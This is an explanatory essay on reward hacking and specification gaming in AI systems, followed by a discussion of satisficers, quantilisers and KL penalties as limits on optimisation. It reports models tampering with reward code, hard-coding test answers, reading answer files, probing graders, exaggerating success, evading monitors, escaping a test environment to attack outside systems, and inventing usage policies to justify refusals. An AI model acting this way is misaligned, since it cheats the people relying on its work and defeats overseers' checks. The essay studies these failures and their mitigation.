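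A model that learns to game tasks in training can also do so in situations that training never covered. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models later rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, and that the artificial series of tasks might not arise in ordinary training. Retraining the models on honest behaviour did not eliminate the reward tampering.

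The evidence on reward training is more consistent than the evidence on capability. It suggests that rewarding a model for passing imperfect checks tends to make it game other checks, unless further training counteracts this. It also fits the finding that o3 became more inclined to seek reward as its training progressed.

### More reasoning and more search

Developers can also make a trained model perform better by letting it think for longer. The extra thinking might reduce gaming if it leads the model to drop an initial plan to cheat, or increase gaming if the model needs time to find a loophole.

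Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high reasoning settings. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low setting allowed about 2,500 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and the high setting 16,000. All six models gamed more at the high setting, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it, so more reasoning didn't consistently increase gaming. Each model also had at least one task in which more reasoning reduced gaming. For example, with more reasoning the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

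Search means producing several candidate solutions and continuing from the ones that score best. In *SpecBench*, an outer program set the coding agent's next task. One of its methods improved a single solution step by step. A second did the same but kept track of the best version so far, and a third explored several branches and expanded the one with the highest visible score.

More steps didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden tests under any of these methods, and some of the worst gaps grew. In the clearest case, an agent that had to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the right result for each test. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had produced a real 7,900-line compiler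 that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search method discarded it because the table scored higher.

This is the same problem as selecting outputs by a noisy score. A longer search is more likely to find and keep a lookup table, even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat. It could equally find a better program that solves the task as intended, and on some tasks it did, so the effect depends on which of the two scores higher on the visible tests.

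Repeated attempts had a smaller effect in *ImpossibleBench*. Letting models resubmit after learning which tests had failed raised their pass rate on the ordinary software problems from 80 per cent to 83, and their rate of gaming on the contradictory ones from 33 per cent to 38. Each failure gives a model a reason to try another method, and on an impossible task only cheating can succeed.

Roth and colleagues gave three models ten word-guessing games in a row and let them remember earlier games. The models often played several games before they found a file with the answers. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Short tests may therefore underestimate how often an agent will exploit loopholes in a long job, because they give it less time to find one and fewer chances to reuse it.

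### Harder and longer tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave the same model two versions of a task, one harder than the other but with the same loophole. The harder version had more data, tighter time limits and other obstacles. Successful honest solutions typically took 12 actions in the original version and 23 in the harder one.

| Model | Runs with shortcuts on standard tasks | Runs with shortcuts on harder tasks |
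|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The changes for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing alone, but it is very unlikely that all 13 would move in the same direction by chance. Rogero says METR found something similar in 2026.

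Roth and colleagues made three games harder by allowing fewer guesses in the word game, adding disks to a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs, and shuffling the tiles of a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. In most games, most of the five models used loopholes more with each increase in difficulty. Each combination had only ten trials, so the individual rates are rough, but the overall pattern agrees with Thaman's.

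Longer tasks show a similar pattern, for partly different reasons. When Thaman joined several steps into one job, shortcuts increased sharply at the fifth step and then levelled off. The fifth step was the first that the agent couldn't check, because the grader used data hidden from the agent. The agent therefore couldn't be sure that honest work would pass, while a shortcut might still look safe.

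In *SpecBench*, the gap in the worst cases, measured as the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in program size. The gap in the worst cases was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The average gap also rose with program size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Larger programs also have more features that can fail to work together, so part of the increase is probably incompetence again.

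METR reported one of the highest rates on long tasks. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a collection of tasks, often by elaborate methods of obtaining the scoring criteria. This doesn't fit well with Thaman's finding of a zero rate for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks were different, and a company's training may suppress shortcuts on familiar, manageable work but not on work the model finds very hard.

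Of the four changes, making tasks harder has the best evidence, because the comparisons keep the model the same and their results agree. Differences in difficulty may also explain some of the disagreement about capability. The effect presumably depends on how hard a task is for a particular model. On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger model will find honest solutions more easily and may game less. But people use stronger models for harder tasks, so the rate of gaming in actual use could stay level or rise even if every fixed test shows a decline.

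### How far to trust the rates

Small differences in a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 gamed 92 per cent of the short problems with contradictory tests when given a loosely worded prompt, but 1 per cent when a stricter prompt told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. With the stricter prompt, o3's rate fell only to 33 per cent. Both prompts told the models not to modify the tests. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* warns that such evaluations are noisy and easy to game.

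Some models gamed less when they were allowed to give up. In the software projects with contradictory tests, the option of calling for human help reduced GPT-5's gaming rate from 54 per cent to 9 and o3's from 49 to 12, though it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. A model with no honest way to finish may cheat because the task seems to demand a result. A model's gaming rate on an impossible task is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could ask for help.

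The setting also affects how often models take shortcuts. When Thaman protected the scoring files, checked each step and limited which files the agents could open, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and the models solved about as many tasks as before. So we can't treat any of these figures as a fixed property of a model.

Developers also train models against exploits they know about. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe how companies repair a training environment when they see a model gaming it. A low rate of gaming may therefore mean that a model has learned to avoid familiar loopholes but would still use a new one. Gray Swan reduces this problem by keeping its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but the general kinds of exploit are well known. On Thaman's harder tasks, shortcuts increased even among models that took none on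 the standard tasks, which is a reason to doubt that training has removed the tendency completely. Training could still have made gaming much rarer in practice, which is what users mostly care about.

A model that recognises a test might also behave better than usual. Models in the eight settings very rarely said they might be in a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that they could see only part of the models' reasoning and that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that the model was less likely to say it was in a test. In some cases this made it more likely to misbehave.

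But recognising a test could also lead a model to game its tasks more often. A programming puzzle with an obvious weakness can look like an invitation to exploit it, and METR suspected that o3 treated some of its tasks this way. Many of the models AISI questioned described their rule-breaking as allowed. So we can't correct the measured rates for test awareness just by raising them all.

The most serious problem is undetected gaming. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, one earlier check found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs, and another found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every run. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 per cent of the successes involved cheating. Models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but properly solved only 26.1 per cent. The studies covered different models, so some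 of the increase may be real, but a careful audit evidently finds much more cheating than a casual one.

Stricter prompts reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 per cent to 8.5. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for published answers towards probing the software that ran the test. Probing might be harder to notice, so the fall in the measured rate could overstate the improvement.

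Automatic monitors miss more cheating when the work is complicated. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models that read the transcripts caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent in large software projects. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a weaker model cheats in 12 per cent of runs and the monitor catches nine-tenths of it, while a stronger model cheats in 20 per cent and the monitor catches just over half. The measured rate would be about 11 per cent for both. AISI's flat trend is therefore compatible with a real increase, but it is equally compatible with no increase, and only better detection can show which is correct.

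### Rarer but more serious?

Counting cheating runs gives inventing a missing summary the same weight as attacking another company's computers. The argument about unintended means is partly about how much harm a system's methods do, and the trend in harm is clearer. Rogero finds that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways, even though the evidence on frequency is mixed. The boat found its lagoon by trial and error, while a current agent can read the scoring software, find a flaw and write code to exploit it.

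Models also game tasks in real use. The research organisation Transluce examined real programming sessions and found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2 per cent as severe. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, apparently to find answers to the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) later reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The simulations ran with the model's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, so they show what it would attempt, not how often ordinary users would see such attacks.

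People could have imagined all of these weaker-looking exploits, but earlier models couldn't have carried out the most serious ones. This supports the premise that a stronger system finds more options. It doesn't establish that the system will choose the harmful options more often, and Gray Swan's figures suggest that some very capable models rarely do on ordinary tasks. However, AISI points out that the damage could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, because each attempt would be harder to detect and could do more harm if it succeeded.

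## Would optimising less hard avoid the problem?

If unwelcome means come from searching hard for high scores, designers could make a system search less hard. In the earlier example of a software bug that inflated one score in 1,000, accepting any output that scored above 2 worked well, while requiring a 5 selected almost only bugged outputs. It is difficult, though, to define "less hard" so that a capable system can't meet the requirement by extreme means.

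### Accepting anything good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) discusses one that needs an average of nine paperclips, so it is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. A maximiser would keep making more, and even one whose utility stopped rising at nine might keep counting its paperclips to be certain it had nine.

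But a threshold sets a minimum and no maximum. If an AI has to make at least 15 widgets, it can meet the goal by efficient methods or by taking over the universe, and the definition doesn't determine which it will choose. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that such an agent could even accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. The reader preferred to count paperclips only up to nine and then take the average, which rules out the gamble. However, an agent that does this is maximising a capped quantity, so it has a reason to make its nine paperclips ever more certain, like the widget-maker that tried to eliminate variance.

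Armstrong mainly worries that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser with the same utility function will do at least as well. Another reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who needs an average of nine paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so she would average only 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself before the toss as a maximiser, who would hold out for ten and average nine.

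Other readers correctly objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, so the essay's title is an overstatement. But the design still allows a satisficer to become a maximiser, because that is also an acceptable option.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on maximising. In its Pac-Man example, going left means being eaten by a ghost, while going right leaves a choice between an apple and a cherry. If we assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in every order, a maximiser chooses to be eaten in two of the six cases. An agent that picks at random among endings worth at least 5 also gets eaten a third of the time on average. The paper's theorem covers many ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect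 its choice. However, it counts possible goals without weighting them by how likely designers are to give them to a system.

A newer proposal, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, has the agent make the average of some quantity equal to a target, so overshooting is also a failure. This rules out filling the universe with widgets, but it doesn't restrict how the agent makes the 15 widgets it is supposed to make.

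### Sampling from the top few per cent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact kind of restraint in 2015. Her quantiliser works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted base distribution over actions, such as how likely a careful person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
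4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, the quantiliser samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that have some probability under the base distribution.

The guarantee follows from the arithmetic. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies each surviving action's probability by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

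Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most the base distribution's expected harm divided by q. Suppose a careful person would take a disastrous action one time in 10,000. With q at 1 per cent, the quantiliser's chance of taking one is at most 1 in 100, even if every disastrous action gets a top score, which would lead a maximiser to take one every time.

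On Yudkowsky's measure, an action in the top 1 per cent has at least 6.6 bits of optimisation power relative to the base distribution. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as q falls.

| q | Minimum optimisation power in bits | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 100% |

Among rules that guarantee the same limit on harm, a quantiliser has the highest average proxy score. To guarantee the limit, a rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, because all the harm might lie in that action. The rule with the highest average score under this constraint gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the constraint allows and the rest none, which is what a quantiliser does.

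MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that is supposed to cure cancer. The AI could cut cancer rates by spreading some other fatal illness, but a person would hardly ever propose this, so a quantiliser would rarely choose it, however well it scored. If the base distribution also gives building a maximiser a very low probability, a quantiliser would rarely do that either, and so it avoids Armstrong's objection to satisficers.

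A related design chooses at random among situations where the observed reward is high enough. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, considers a robot whose reward readings are inflated in the shower. A maximiser would stay in the shower. A robot that finds many places with high readings and picks one at random will probably end up somewhere the reward is real, as long as false high readings are much rarer than true ones.

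### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people in some job cause a disaster one time in 100, a 1 per cent quantiliser could cause one every time. MIRI also mentions a subtler problem that Taylor found. When ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad consequences, the good consequences may balance the bad in the base distribution, but a quantiliser can multiply the harm without keeping the benefit.

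Repeated choices are another weakness. A system that makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, will cause ten disasters on average. The problem is worse when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose a job consists of 100 yes-or-no decisions. In each, one answer scores higher on the proxy, and the base distribution gives both answers a probability of one half. A system that always chooses from the top half will give all 100 higher-scoring answers. This at most doubles the probability of any single answer, but it makes certain a sequence that had about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance. If that sequence is disastrous, limiting each decision separately provides no useful protection.

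The remedy is to treat the whole job as one action and quantilise over complete plans. With q at 1 per cent, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely, but the system will get only about 63 of the 100 preferred answers on average, compared with 50 by tossing coins. That factor of 100 allows 6.6 bits of optimisation for the entire job, so this safeguard reduces performance most on long jobs.

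More generally, a quantiliser can't safely find strategies that its base distribution would almost never produce. Suppose a person would think of a brilliant plan one time in a billion. To choose it reliably, the quantiliser needs a q of about a billionth, which makes the guarantee useless unless disasters are much rarer than that. This would rule out many of the unexpected solutions that people want from a capable machine.

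A defender can reply that the guarantee describes the worst case. If harmful actions are no more common at the top of the ranking than elsewhere, lowering q doesn't increase harm. The best 1 per cent of human work would also be good enough for many jobs. Both points are fair, although the worst case is realistic when the harm itself raises the score.

Choosing q is also difficult. In the example with the software bug, the top 10 per cent of outputs have an average value of 1.7 and the top 1 per cent 2.4, but the top 0.1 per cent are all bugged and average zero. A designer who knew this would choose something near 1 per cent, but could also just fix the bug.

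*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simple games, with recordings of human play as the base distribution. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned until it fell over. Maximisers gamed the proxy in all three games, and quantilisers got higher true scores.

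Quantilisers compared less favourably with plain imitation. A quantiliser that copied the top 1 per cent of the hopping runs did much better than one that copied all of them, but in the other two games quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitators. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee requires demonstrations that aren't too harmful on average and a limit on how far the proxy can understate an action's true value. Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* that without that limit only pure imitation has a guarantee, because a quantiliser might discard the rare, badly scored actions that made the demonstrations safe.

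### Penalties and other limits in language models

Developers of language models already limit optimisation with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a number β sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

The penalty resembles quantilising but doesn't cap how much more likely any one action can become. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's probability in the reference model by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose β is 1, ordinary answers score 0, and a worthless answer with a one-in-a-million chance gets a mistaken score of 10. The best policy gives that answer about 2 per cent of the time. If the mistaken score is 20, the share rises to 99.8 per cent. A 1 per cent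 quantiliser would give that answer at most one time in 10,000, whatever its score. This is why the penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues proved.

The reference model may be a poor standard too. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a reference model that only predicts what a trusted person would do. In unfamiliar situations, such a predictor has to give some probability to behaviour the person would never choose, and a strong optimiser can exploit this. They prove that the penalty then becomes unreliable for advanced agents. Current systems are too weak to show the exact failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the theory is relevant in practice. A quantiliser would have the same problem, since its base distribution would probably also come from a predictive model. Its harm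 would still be at most 1/q times the predictor's, but the predictor might be much more dangerous than the person.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left out the KL penalty by default because they had not found that it improved performance. They trained small language models on marks from other models that acted as judges, and checked the results with a stronger judge. When the training judges marked answers without reasoning first, the training score kept rising while the stronger judge's marks began to fall.

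When the judges reasoned before marking, one small model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. The stronger judge also gave these responses high marks, and they won about 90 per cent of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing benchmark. So a high mark from a better judge didn't show that the model had avoided gaming.

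Other researchers have tried to steer the search instead of shortening it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits are often sharp peaks, where a small change such as unusual formatting greatly raises the score. They penalise steep gradients so that training favours flatter regions, where the score is more likely to be accurate. When a small model learned school mathematics from an AI judge, the gradient penalty prevented the model from fooling the judge. The method also did better than a KL penalty across the experiments. It may not help with an exploit that works for a broad range of answers, since the score can also be wrong across a flat region.

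In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict changes to a model's parameters to directions taken from training runs in which the model didn't game its reward. In mathematical tasks, this delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the model's performance. The delay is useful if developers stop training before the shortcuts appear, but it isn't a limit like the quantiliser's.

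The closest common method to a quantiliser is best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers and a scorer picks the best. An answer can be chosen only if it is among those N, so its chance of being chosen is at most N times its chance under the model. Picking the best of 100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a 1 per cent quantiliser. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that this method can still be gamed when the scorer is accurate only for typical answers, and proposes lowering the scores of atypical ones. That should remove many exploits, but it could also penalise good answers that are unusual, such as AlphaZero's queen move.

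### The incentive to optimise harder

A company that limits how hard its system optimises gives up some of the score, and its competitors may not do the same. The KL penalty is a mild limit, yet Ackermann and colleagues report that it slows training and may not improve performance, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Those developers may have had good technical reasons, but a stricter limit that reduced performance more would be harder to keep.

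One reply is that companies have their own reason to show some restraint, because gaming a measure gains nothing for customers and optimising past the peak makes the product worse. This reason holds only when customers notice the failures and are the ones harmed by them. It fails when the harm falls on other people, as with a factory that pollutes a river, or appears only after the sale.

A rule that applied to every company would remove the advantage of optimising harder, but it would have to cover how people use a system as well as how the system chooses actions. Someone could run a 1 per cent quantiliser 100 times and keep only the highest-scoring result. A harmful action could then be up to 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, even though a single run could make it at most 100 times as likely.
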